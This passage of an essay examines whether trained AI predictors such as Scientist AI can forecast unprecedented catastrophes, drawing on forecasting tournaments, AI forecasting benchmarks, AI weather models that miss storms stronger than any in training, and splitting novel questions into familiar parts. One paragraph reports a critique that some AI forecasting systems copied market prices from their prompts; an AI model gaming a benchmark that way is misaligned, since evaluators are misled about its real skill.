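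Some errors can be found without observing any outcomes, because probabilities have to be consistent with each other. For example, the chance that the monsoon weakens by at least 20% cannot be higher than the chance that it weakens by at least 10%. Training for Scientist AI works by removing such inconsistencies, so it would catch some mistakes before a disaster reveals them. But if a network understates both chances by a factor of 100, they are still consistent, so this training would not catch the error.

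### People forecasting catastrophes

Human forecasters face the same lack of feedback, and one large experiment shows what happens to their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Some participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks. The others were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions over short periods, generally up to two years, but no special knowledge of these subjects.

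Participants gave probabilities for catastrophe, human extinction and dozens of shorter-range questions, and explained their reasons. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Participants then discussed their forecasts, and the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting what other participants would say. The second bonus substituted for feedback, because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to see who was right.

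The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. For extinction, the medians were 6% and 1%. The groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. People who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that their answers partly reflected a general outlook on risk.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate. They write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been carefully updating on evidence like ideal Bayesians. It is less puzzling if people look for confirmation of what they already think when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made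 extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

There are more ordinary explanations too. According to readers' comments on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled that others often took more than a week to reply, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. The experts who signed up also may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

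The wording of the question also affected estimates, at least among the general public. In a separate survey, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds produced estimates about a million times lower than people who gave it as a percentage. Someone who made an error that large about rain or elections would soon find out. An employee of the institute replied in the comments that the size of the wording effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller among experts and superforecasters, but added that little research exists on how people forecast low probabilities.

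Waiting will not settle the disagreement quickly either. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the superforecasters' 1% estimate of extinction over the experts' 6% by about 1.05 to 1. A century without a catastrophe would favour the superforecasters' 9% over the experts' 20% by about 1.14 to 1. In a Forecasting Research Institute follow-up with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, but a century without such a catastrophe would favour the sceptics by only about 1.25 to 1.

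Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute analysed 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, and too little in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

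Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about improbable events that then did not happen. A rule that always predicts no change would look good on catastrophe questions until a catastrophe happened, just as the overconfident network in the million-question test comes out ahead as long as nothing goes wrong.

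### Tests of AI forecasters

AI systems now take tests of this kind too, mostly on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. These questions are easy to score because they are clearly worded and settle quickly. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested language models on 1,367 events from the American market Kalshi. Sport accounted for 76% of them, entertainment for 8%, politics for 7% and everything else for 9%. Even long shots in sport have plenty of precedent when a league has decades of results, so at most about a quarter of the events could have been unprecedented, and the real share was probably much smaller. If unprecedented catastrophes came up once in 10,000 questions, a set of this size would contain 0.14 of them on average.

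Other tests are narrower still. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models forecast each of the tournament's 104 football matches as a win, a draw or a loss. Every match took place after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have seen the results, as they might have in older tests. But football has a century of match records to learn from, so the test does not show how well the models forecast rare events.

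Test designers have reasons to avoid questions about rare events. A forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* finds questions about quantities in the middle range more useful than yes-or-no questions about rare events. If a test asks about 200 events that each have a 0.5% chance of happening, only one is expected to happen, and the ranking of forecasters depends mostly on luck.

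ForecastBench, a test with 1,000 automatically updated questions, comes closest to the harder kind. In 2024 expert human forecasters clearly outperformed the best language models on it. Two years later, according to *The copier line*, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters, and that one system had ranked above them on questions from prediction markets. The institute regards market questions as the harder test because they call for judgement about novel, one-off events. But many of these questions are familiar in the sense that matters for evidence. The next election, for example, is a new event, but the theories that explain past elections mostly agree about it.

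Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. It objects that the human participants answered many questions in little time and without teams, and that AI developers now know what the questions look like and where the answers come from. It also points out that some systems copied market prices from their prompts. This last objection matters most for catastrophes, because copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast an election, but there is no market price to copy for the tenth year of an aerosol programme.

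Calibration is different from accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives 20% happen about 20% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which introduced a calibration test based on Kalshi questions, notes that ForecastBench mainly measures accuracy. On the Prophet questions, every model tested was better calibrated than the market.

The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, is an average. It groups forecasts by their stated probability, compares each group's average forecast with how often the events happened, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If one forecast in 10,000 is 0.01% where it should be 1%, this adds at most 0.0001 percentage points to the error. Researchers typically report errors of a few percentage points for good systems. Weather researchers know this problem well, and *Probabilistic AI models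 outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) notes that forecasts can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for extremes.

A forecaster can also score well on calibration with little effort. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that on questions about improbable events, always giving the base rate produces better calibration than trying to work out each answer. If 1% of untried interventions end badly, a network that output 1% for all of them would be perfectly calibrated but would not help identify the dangerous ones.

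The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is biased towards questions with probabilities near 50%. Lower scores are better. *Pitfalls* gives an example with 50 questions that have a 50% base rate and 50 that have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who knows the answer to every rare question but nothing about the others scores about 0.125. A forecaster who has no skill on the rare questions but lowers their score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.1 overall. The Brier score therefore rewards a modest improvement on the common questions more than perfect foresight about the rare ones.

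Calibration can fail even between sets of fairly ordinary questions. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) corrected language models' forecasts with standard methods that learn from past errors, then applied the corrections to 3,208 Kalshi questions that had resolved after August 2025. The standard methods made calibration worse on the new questions. A new method from the same paper, which estimates how uncertain each forecast is, stayed calibrated and did better than models built specially for forecasting, so a change of questions does not have to ruin calibration. But both sets were market questions, and the change between them is small compared with the change from market questions to questions about a first attempt at cooling the planet.

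### Whether ordinary skill carries over

A good record on ordinary questions is still some evidence of skill on rare ones. A forecaster who looks for base rates, notices when sources disagree and avoids unwarranted certainty will do the same on rare questions. A network answers every query with the same weights, so what it learns about evaporation from a million routine queries is available for the monsoon query. Nobody should trust a system to forecast the effects of a decade of sulphate if it cannot forecast next week's rainfall in Mumbai.

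The strength of this evidence depends on how often systems that are bad at the rare questions still pass the ordinary test. Suppose half of all candidate systems are reliable on rare questions. The reliable ones pass an ordinary test 90% of the time, and the unreliable ones pass it 60% of the time, since most of the test has nothing to do with catastrophes. A system that passes is then reliable with probability 0.45/0.75, or 60%, up from 50%. A system that fails is reliable with probability 0.05/0.25, or 20%. These figures are invented, but failing an ordinary test is typically much stronger evidence that a system is unreliable on rare questions than passing is that it is reliable.

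The tournament provides the only direct evidence on whether short-range skill predicts long-range views. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. This is weak evidence against the reply, because 38 questions are few and the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which left little difference in skill to correlate with anything. The lack of correlation also doesn't show who is right about 2100. But more accurate participants tended to give neither higher nor lower estimates, so a government could not have used short-range records to choose between 6% and 1%.

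*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the same doubt about predictions of when AI will match human abilities in general. Forecasters may be well calibrated on short-range, precisely worded questions and poorly calibrated on long-range, vague ones, and nobody can check their calibration on an event that happens once and has not happened yet. Precise wording would help only with the vagueness. The monsoon question has a clear threshold and a fixed ten-year period, but no earlier cases to check forecasters against.

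A better test of the reply would use questions that resemble the risk being estimated but have known answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports a test of this kind, with language models acting as a panel of experts on cybersecurity risk. The researchers hid one AI agent's measured success rate on a set of hacking tasks, showed the panel the other agents' rates, and asked for the missing number. The panel's estimates were well calibrated, with errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. This is evidence that such systems can estimate a quantity they have not been given. But the panel was interpolating between known results, with about 20 other agents to compare in two of the three sets of tasks.

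The panel also gave a range of plausible values with each estimate, but the range contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The central estimates were good, but the ranges were often too narrow, even with closely similar cases to learn from. For a government deciding on an aerosol programme, accurate ranges matter more than accurate central estimates, because a guardrail depends on the top of the range.

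## What record-breaking weather shows about trained predictors

Weather is probably the best field for testing trained predictors on events beyond their training data. Records fall somewhere in the world almost every day, the outcomes are known quickly, and several very different systems forecast the same event. Researchers can even retrain a weather model without the worst storms and test how well it forecasts them.

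### Two ways to forecast

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture in steps of a few minutes. It uses approximate formulas for processes smaller than a box, such as single clouds. The equations apply in the same way whether or not the resulting temperature has ever occurred. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading system of this kind. Its HRES forecast is a single run at high resolution, and its ensemble forecast is 50 runs from slightly different starting points. The share of ensemble runs in which an event happens is the forecast probability of that event.

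AI weather models learn from past weather instead of solving physical equations. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction that ECMWF made by combining old observations with a physics-based model. The network predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, and training reduces its average error. For a five-day forecast, the network runs 20 times, with each output becoming the next input. At six-hour intervals, the years 1979 to 2015 provide about 54,000 states to learn from.

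Trained models forecast everyday weather well. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures. GenCast, a later DeepMind model that produces an ensemble, beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320. These measures average over the whole globe and every day of the test period, so they give rare days little weight.

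### Storms left out of training

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on versions of the ERA5 weather dataset with different storms removed. This let them create gray swans, which are events that physics allows but the record does not contain.

The air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone falls as the storm strengthens. One version of the training data left out every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all the storms in Categories 3 to 5, the upper part of the five-step hurricane scale. For comparison, a second version kept all the data, and a third left out a random quarter but kept every strong storm. Five networks were trained on each version, in case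 one did well or badly by luck. The networks were tested on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, which corresponds roughly to Category 5.

Hurricane Lee in 2023 was one of the 20. Its winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts of it with each version. When the training data included strong storms, almost all the forecasts showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Without strong storms in the training data, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first, then strengthening slowly and staying above 980 hPa for five days. A forecaster using these would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and seen no sign of a problem in the output.

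The same thing happened with the other storms. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in training, the network predicted that it would weaken, back towards the range it had practised. Otherwise, these networks did about as well as the others, including on global weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and even the paths of Category 5 storms, which follow large-scale winds that are not rare. Someone looking only at the usual scores would have seen little difference between the networks.

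The networks' forecasts reached about 980 hPa, 8 hPa past the limit of the training set, but the test storms went at least 18 hPa past it. So a network may work for a storm a little stronger than any in its data and still fail on a much stronger one.

Removing strong storms from the training data for only one ocean harmed forecasts less. Networks trained without strong western Pacific storms still forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many of the Category 5 storms there, because they had learnt from strong storms in other oceans. But they matched the networks trained on the full data for only 3 of the 13 test storms in that region. Networks trained without strong North Atlantic storms also kept some skill in that ocean.

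The version of the training data without any strong tropical cyclones still contained plenty of storms at higher latitudes with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the network with tropical cyclones. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive the higher-latitude storms, whereas heat from condensing water vapour drives tropical cyclones.

The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues suspect that other AI weather models share the weakness because they learn in much the same way, but they allow that a network might learn some other extremes from weaker examples. They also cite earlier work in which AI weather models correctly predicted how the atmosphere responds to small local disturbances unlike any pattern in their training data. Such networks therefore seem to learn some of the atmosphere's dynamics, but evidently not enough to extrapolate from Category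 2 storms to Category 5.

### Rain that had only fallen elsewhere

On 16 April 2024 a storm dropped 144 mm of rain on Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. Averaged over a box 100 km across, the rainfall in the ERA5 reanalysis was 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest value for that box in the AI models' training data was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model, still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm quite accurately.

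A network could manage this by extrapolation or translocation. Extrapolation means learning from weaker storms around Dubai and continuing the pattern to a strength the data do not contain. Translocation means learning from storms of similar or greater strength elsewhere and applying the lesson to Dubai. The training data offered plenty of material for translocation, because many storms of the same type between 20° and 50° north had brought as much rain or more. The storm was new for Dubai mainly because southerly winds and moist air of about this strength, which had each occurred there before, had never occurred together to this degree.

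To find out which mechanism was responsible, Sun and colleagues trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped the rain in every similar storm outside the Dubai area at 30 mm and left the Dubai data unchanged. They reasoned that this would make no difference if the network had been extrapolating from local storms. But the forecast for the 2024 storm dropped from over 50 mm to slightly above 30 mm. The network still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, and its global accuracy over 72 test dates barely changed.

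This is good evidence that the network's forecast for Dubai depends on what it learnt from other places. It is weaker evidence about extrapolation, because the altered data falsely showed that storms of this type never bring more than 30 mm, and even a network capable of extrapolating might have learnt that. The cyclone experiment is a cleaner test because it simply left out the strong examples.

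Translocation also has limits near the top of the range. Sun and colleagues tested GraphCast on the five heaviest storms of the same type from 2020 to 2023, which brought 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. These were rare but not unprecedented, since the training data contained a storm of 126 mm. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm.

Rarity is one reason for this, and blurring is another. Suppose 60 mm of rain will fall in one of two neighbouring boxes and nobody can tell which. A forecast of 60 mm in one box and none in the other is right half the time and wrong in both boxes otherwise, so its squared errors total 3,600 on average. A forecast of 30 mm in both boxes always has squared errors totalling 1,800. Training on squared error therefore favours the 30 mm forecast, even though it is certain to be wrong about the peak. Another AI model, FuXi, forecast only about 25 mm for Dubai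 five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, when there was less doubt about where the rain would fall. Its training data were the same both times, so rarity alone can't explain the lower forecast.

### AI against physics on records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of record heat, cold and wind worldwide in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. According to the summary in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), the AI models underestimated how often records would fall and by how much, most of all for heat, and the physics-based model HRES did better. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies and also concluded that physics-based models keep an advantage on records, though they found less evidence on records than on ordinary extremes. Individual cases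 can favour either kind of model. Two studies in their review reached opposite conclusions about the North American freeze of February 2021, using different AI models and different physics-based ones.

Wessel and colleagues object that most such comparisons use AI models that issue a single forecast. They instead compared ensemble forecasts over land for every day of 2022. The AI systems were GenCast and a newer DeepMind model, WeatherNext 2. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the highest value for that place, month and hour of the day between 1979 and 2017.

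In forecasts made three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble, and GenCast's was 21% lower. Between 39% and 45% of the records, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, were hotter than all 50 of ECMWF's runs, while 9% to 17% were hotter than all of WeatherNext 2's. Records happened 48% more often than ECMWF's ensemble predicted, but only about 3% less often than WeatherNext 2 predicted.

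Part of that gap arises because the physics-based ensemble's runs are known to be too alike near the ground. A standard statistical correction of the kind weather services use reduced ECMWF's missed records to between 9% and 16%, as good as the AI models. But the corrected forecasts overestimated the probability of records, and their Brier score for records was only 14% better than the raw ensemble's. *Beyond the record* (2026), which covers more than heat, reports that probabilistic AI systems beat leading physics-based ones for most of the variables and lead times it examined, even in conditions beyond local records.

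Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The AI models still did better than ECMWF's ensemble, but about half of the station records were hotter than all 64 of the AI models' runs. Some of the gap comes from comparing a forecast for a whole grid box with a single thermometer, and even a perfect ensemble would miss some records. Still, the hottest run was not a reliable upper limit for record heat.

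For tropical cyclones, the results differ between a storm's path and its strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three probabilistic AI models with ECMWF's ensemble on 178 cyclones. Among the 41 storms from 2025 that met their criteria, WeatherNext 2 gave more probability to the storm's actual path than ECMWF's ensemble did in about 90% of cases, and GenCast did so in 78%. The AI models' lead was larger around the cyclones than over the whole globe. But WeatherNext 2 and GenCast underestimated peak winds for much of the forecast, while ECMWF's error in peak winds stayed under 10%.

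The AI models may have inherited this weakness from ERA5, which also understates cyclone winds. Their storms were too weak but had a realistic link between wind and pressure, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84 compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's own analysis. The test included only storms that actually reached hurricane strength, so it could not count false alarms. Chalumeau and colleagues also mention another benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted cyclone paths better than the AI models tested.

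Unusual storm paths are also harder to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that, for storms from 2020 to 2024, Huawei's Pangu-Weather predicted paths better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing forecasts of the average outcome with forecasts of one possible outcome. If a city's record is 40 °C, for example, tomorrow might have a 20% chance of reaching 42 °C and an 80% chance of reaching 36 °C. A network trained on squared error outputs the average, 37.2 °C, so it never forecasts a record. A single physics-based run behaves more like a random draw from the two temperatures. Over 100 such days, it forecasts a record 20 times on average and is right on 4 of them, with 16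 false alarms and 16 misses. The network misses all 20 records and raises no false alarms.

The single run scores better if researchers look only at the days when a record fell. Over all days, the network scores better, with a mean squared error of 5.8 against 11.5, although both forecasts use the same information. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds this pattern in real forecasts. Physics-based models usually score better when the score counts only events that happened, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, while AI models usually score better when it penalises false alarms more than misses. The two kinds of model contain about the same amount of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a scoring method designed to treat single forecasts of either kind fairly, and found GraphCast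 and FuXi the most informative in most settings, even at record levels.

The difference matters to somebody who has to act on the forecast. In the example, suppose the city can protect itself for a cost of 1 a day. Its total costs over the 100 days depend on how much it loses when a record falls and it is unprotected:

| Forecast the city acts on | Loss of 2 per record day | Loss of 20 per record day |
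| --- | --- | --- |
| The average, 37.2 °C | 40 | 400 |
| A single run | 52 | 340 |
| A probability of 20% | 40 | 100 |

Messori and colleagues describe a study that found the same pattern in real forecasts. HRES was more valuable where protection was cheap compared with the losses, and AIFS was more valuable where it was expensive. Catastrophes are cases where protection is cheap compared with the losses. A probability forecast does at least as well as either model in both cases, provided the probability is right, because a city can use it to work out whether protection is worth the price.

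Scoring doesn't explain everything, because the variable matters even when all the systems issue probabilities. Temperature and storm paths depend on broad patterns that networks learn well, while peak winds and heavy rain depend on small-scale detail. Lead time seems to change the size of the gap more than its direction, at least for heat. WeatherNext 2 and GenCast had an advantage of about 30% at twelve hours and 14% to 18% at five days. In the review by Messori and colleagues, AI models that issue a single forecast tended to fall behind HRES on extremes after five to seven days. This makes sense because the range of possible weather widens with time, so an average blurs more of it.

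Which events count as records depends on the dataset. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5 instead of the operational analysis, the AI models lost much of their lead, and ECMWF's ensemble overtook them on some measures.

None of this fully reconciles the heat results with the cyclone experiment, in which the networks failed completely. The remaining difference is what counts as a record. Wessel and colleagues define records separately for each place, month and hour, so a mild January night in Paris can set a record at a temperature that is ordinary there in May. Most of their records are probably unprecedented only locally, and a network can often forecast those by translocation. In the cyclone experiment, the training data contained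 no comparable storms from any part of the world, so the two results are compatible. Wessel and colleagues say that their findings do not rule out a limit on extrapolation, and they suggest more experiments in which researchers remove extreme events from the training data and retrain the networks.

### Making the missing cases

If a network fails because its training data contain no strong storms, one remedy is to add synthetic ones. Giving rare events extra weight helps with rare queries, but it can't help here because there are no examples to weight.

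Rare-event sampling lets researchers produce extremes in a physics-based model with far fewer simulations. Suppose a heatwave of a certain size occurs in one summer out of 1,000. A hundred simulated summers would probably not contain one. With rare-event sampling, researchers pause the 100 runs early in the summer, keep the ten that seem most likely to end in such a heatwave, and continue each as ten slightly different copies. They do this twice more at later dates. If their guesses are good, the final 100 runs represent roughly the most extreme thousandth of all summers, so many of them contain the heatwave. The researchers know how much each copy should count, so they can still calculate the heatwave's true probability.

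Rare event sampling depends on the guess made at each pause in the simulation, and a fast AI model can make that guess. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) does this by combining an AI emulator with a climate model called PlaSim. Sun and colleagues propose adding storms generated by this kind of sampling to an AI model's training data, but they haven't tested whether that fixes the failure they found.

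In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) use a weather model to create altered versions of real storms. Hurricane Sandy swerved west into the American coast in 2012, while Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. With small changes to Fiona's starting conditions, the model produced a storm like Sandy, but with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They obtained similar results for four other Atlantic hurricanes. Small changes to a real storm's starting conditions can apparently produce one worse than any on record.

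Both methods need a simulator that people can trust outside the range of recorded events. Meteorologists have one because the equations of motion hold in a storm of any strength, although the approximate formulas for clouds may not. No such simulator exists for most untried technologies.

### From storms to untried technologies

A scientific predictor differs from these networks in two ways that could help it. It returns probabilities, so it need not be limited by the averaging that kept some AI models from ever forecasting a record. It can also use theories, not just examples. GraphCast had no equations, so it needed examples of strong storms from somewhere in the world, while a physics-based model needed none. If Scientist AI gave weight to a theory that contained the right equations, and its network actually worked through them, it could in principle forecast a storm stronger than any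 on record.

A network may not work through the equations, because amortized inference trains it to produce the right answers on practised questions, and it can often do that by learning patterns instead of calculating. When a question is hard because of how people behave, there may be no equations to use. No theory of how a neighbouring state reacts to a failed harvest is nearly as reliable as the equations for how air moves.

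Other trained predictors seem likely to fail the way the cyclone networks did. When a storm was stronger than any in their data, the networks forecast one near the top of the range they had seen, in the same format as any other forecast. A predictor trained on accounts of past technologies could similarly predict that the worst outcome of a new technology would be about as bad as the worst so far. Its scores on ordinary questions would reveal this error no better than FourCastNet's did.

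Translocation probably carries over too, along with its main condition, that the mechanism must be the same. This is somewhat encouraging for the aerosol programme, because volcanoes are not the only precedent. Sulphate from industrial pollution dimmed the sunlight over much of Asia for decades in the late twentieth century and, many climate scientists think, weakened the monsoon. But that sulphate stayed low in the air and close to its sources, while the programme would spread particles far above the weather. The pollution could therefore be like a storm in another ocean, where the lesson mostly transfers, or like a storm at higher latitudes with the same pressure but a different cause. Meteorologists could tell these storms apart because they already understood both kinds, but with an untried technology, people are often asking what the mechanism is.

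Weather researchers could also check their models more easily. They found the weakness in FourCastNet because 20 Category 5 storms occurred after the training period and because they could retrain the model from scratch without such storms. Developers of a scientific predictor could use the same method on past surprises. For example, they could train a system only on text written before 1985 and ask it how likely Antarctica was to lose much of its ozone soon. A low probability would be weak evidence either way, since no atmospheric model of the time included the mechanism. A high probability would be better evidence of extrapolation than any the weather models have yet given, provided the training data contained no later text.

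## Breaking a novel question into familiar ones

A question with no precedent may break down into familiar ones. In the early 1940s, physicists working on the first nuclear bomb worried that it might set the atmosphere alight if nitrogen nuclei in the air fused and released enough heat to keep the reaction going. The answer depended on how much energy nitrogen releases by fusing at a given temperature, and how fast air at that temperature loses energy as radiation. Physicists understood the radiation well and could set an upper limit on the energy from fusion. In a 1946 Los Alamos report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the two and found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

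If most questions about catastrophe can be broken down this way, it matters much less that the whole questions are unfamiliar, because a scientific predictor would need practice only on the parts.

### When splitting helps

Let H be the harm and x the novel premise, such as a first aerosol programme. Let z be an intermediate fact that can turn out in several ways, exactly one of which will be true. Then

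P(H | x) = Σ P(H | z, x) × P(z | x)

where the sum runs over the ways z can turn out. Each term is the probability, given x, that z turns out that way and the harm happens. Together the terms cover every way the harm can happen, so the identity always holds.

It therefore also holds when z is useless. If z is the result of a coin toss, P(H | heads, x) and P(H | tails, x) both equal P(H | x), so the predictor faces the same question it could not answer before, once for each outcome.

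A useful z satisfies P(H | z, x) = P(H | z), which means that once z is known, learning that the novel premise x brought it about doesn't change the probability of the harm H. That probability can then be estimated from past cases in which something else brought about z. In the bomb example, z is the temperature of the air, because the rate of fusion depends on how hot the nitrogen is and not on what heated it. The physicists didn't have to predict how hot the air would get, because the reaction died out at every temperature.

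Splitting can also help when x still matters once z is known, provided that P(H | z, x) is familiar. A new drug might raise blood pressure and also make blood clot more easily, so the risk of a stroke would depend on the drug as well as the patient's blood pressure. But if doctors have prescribed similar drugs for decades, they know how often patients with a given blood pressure have strokes while taking one.

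Causal models can help us look for a suitable z. In their 2025 plan for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues describe a causal model as a graph that breaks knowledge into simple mechanisms, each linking a statement to its direct causes. If z includes all the direct causes of H, and x is not one of them, then x is irrelevant to H once z is known.

Splitting a novel question only moves the novelty, however, usually into P(z | x). If z were a complete record of the atmosphere and oceans for ten years, x would be irrelevant to the monsoon, but predicting z would be harder than answering the original question. If z were only "the planet cools by more than 0.3 °C", it would be fairly easy to predict, but x would still matter a great deal to the monsoon. Splitting works best when an intermediate z is both predictable from x and detailed enough to make x irrelevant to H, but such a z may not exist.

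### The monsoon question in four steps

An aerosol programme would affect Indian rainfall through an obvious chain of causes. The particles block sunlight, which cools land and sea, which changes the winds, which changes the rain.

| Step | Evidence | What stays novel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Particles: how much sulphate stays aloft, in droplets of what size | Satellite and balloon measurements after Pinatubo, laboratory work on droplets | Fresh gas condenses on old droplets, which may grow, fall sooner and reflect less sunlight per tonne |
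| Cooling: how much the land and the sea cool | Temperatures after eruptions, the physics of sunlight | An ocean that goes on cooling for ten years or more |
| Circulation: whether the monsoon winds weaken | Wind records, including those after eruptions and under industrial pollution | A stratosphere that stays unusually warm for years, because the droplets also absorb heat |
| Rainfall: how much rain the winds bring | More than a century of rain gauges | Little, if winds and temperatures stay within the recorded range |

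Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the droplets stay small enough to cool the planet strongly. The chance that the land cools much more than the sea is 50% if they do and 10% if they don't. The winds weaken with a probability of 60% if the land cools much more than the sea, and 10% otherwise. Rainfall ends up at least 10% short with a probability of 70% if the winds weaken, and 5% otherwise. Then the probabilities are:

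- land cools much more than sea: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38
- winds weaken: 0.38 × 0.6 + 0.62 × 0.1 = 0.29
- rainfall falls short: 0.29 × 0.7 + 0.71 × 0.05 ≈ 0.24

Every step of this calculation relies on the irrelevance condition. The condition is most believable for rainfall, which depends on the winds and the moisture they carry, regardless of what weakened the winds. It is doubtful for the winds themselves, because in climate models a warmer stratosphere can shift winds near the ground by itself, so the particles may still matter even when we know how much the land and sea cool. If that effect raised the chance of weak winds from 10% to 40% in cases where the land does not cool much more than the sea, the final answer would rise from 24% to 36%.

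The cooling step could push the answer the other way. Land cools within months of an eruption, while the ocean has little time to respond. During a ten-year programme the ocean would keep cooling, and the difference in cooling between land and ocean might shrink. If the 50% were really 20%, the final answer would fall to 17%.

A government that refuses any programme with a risk above 5% would refuse in all three cases, so rough estimates of the parts are enough for that decision. Approval is harder to support. Because the terms in the sum are all positive, one likely route to harm justifies refusal, but approval requires every route to be improbable, including those that involve novel steps.

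Sudden termination is a further problem, because the query assumes that the injections continue for ten years. Governments can decide to start a programme, but they can't guarantee that a war or an election won't stop it in year six. The query should therefore assume only that the programme starts, with an early end as one of the ways z can turn out. Part of what would follow an early end is familiar, since temperatures recovered within a few years of Pinatubo. But the eruption masked only a year or two of greenhouse warming. A long programme would mask much more, which would appear within a few years of the programme stopping, and nobody has observed global warming that fast. There is also no comparable programme from which to estimate the chance of an early end.

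An early end would also make a 10% shortfall over the whole decade less likely, because rainfall in the remaining years might return towards normal. The rapid warming could still ruin harvests, so a predictor would need a separate query about that harm.

### How Scientist AI would split a question

The network in Scientist AI can answer a query directly or go through intermediate statements. Bengio and colleagues compare the direct route to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System 1", which is fast and intuitive, and warn that its answers may be incoherent and brittle on unfamiliar inputs. The slower route depends on the Explainer, a second trained model that proposes a small set of statements relevant to the query and can also propose a structure for them, such as a chain or a graph of causes.

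For the monsoon, the Explainer might propose "the droplets stay small", "the land cools much more than the sea" and "the monsoon winds weaken". The network assigns a probability to the first statement given x, and the system draws true or false with that probability. It does the same for each later statement, given the draws so far. The network then gives the probability of a rainfall shortfall. The system repeats this, often with other sets of statements, and averages the shortfall probabilities. Because each statement is either true or false, the probability of a whole chain is the product of its conditional probabilities.

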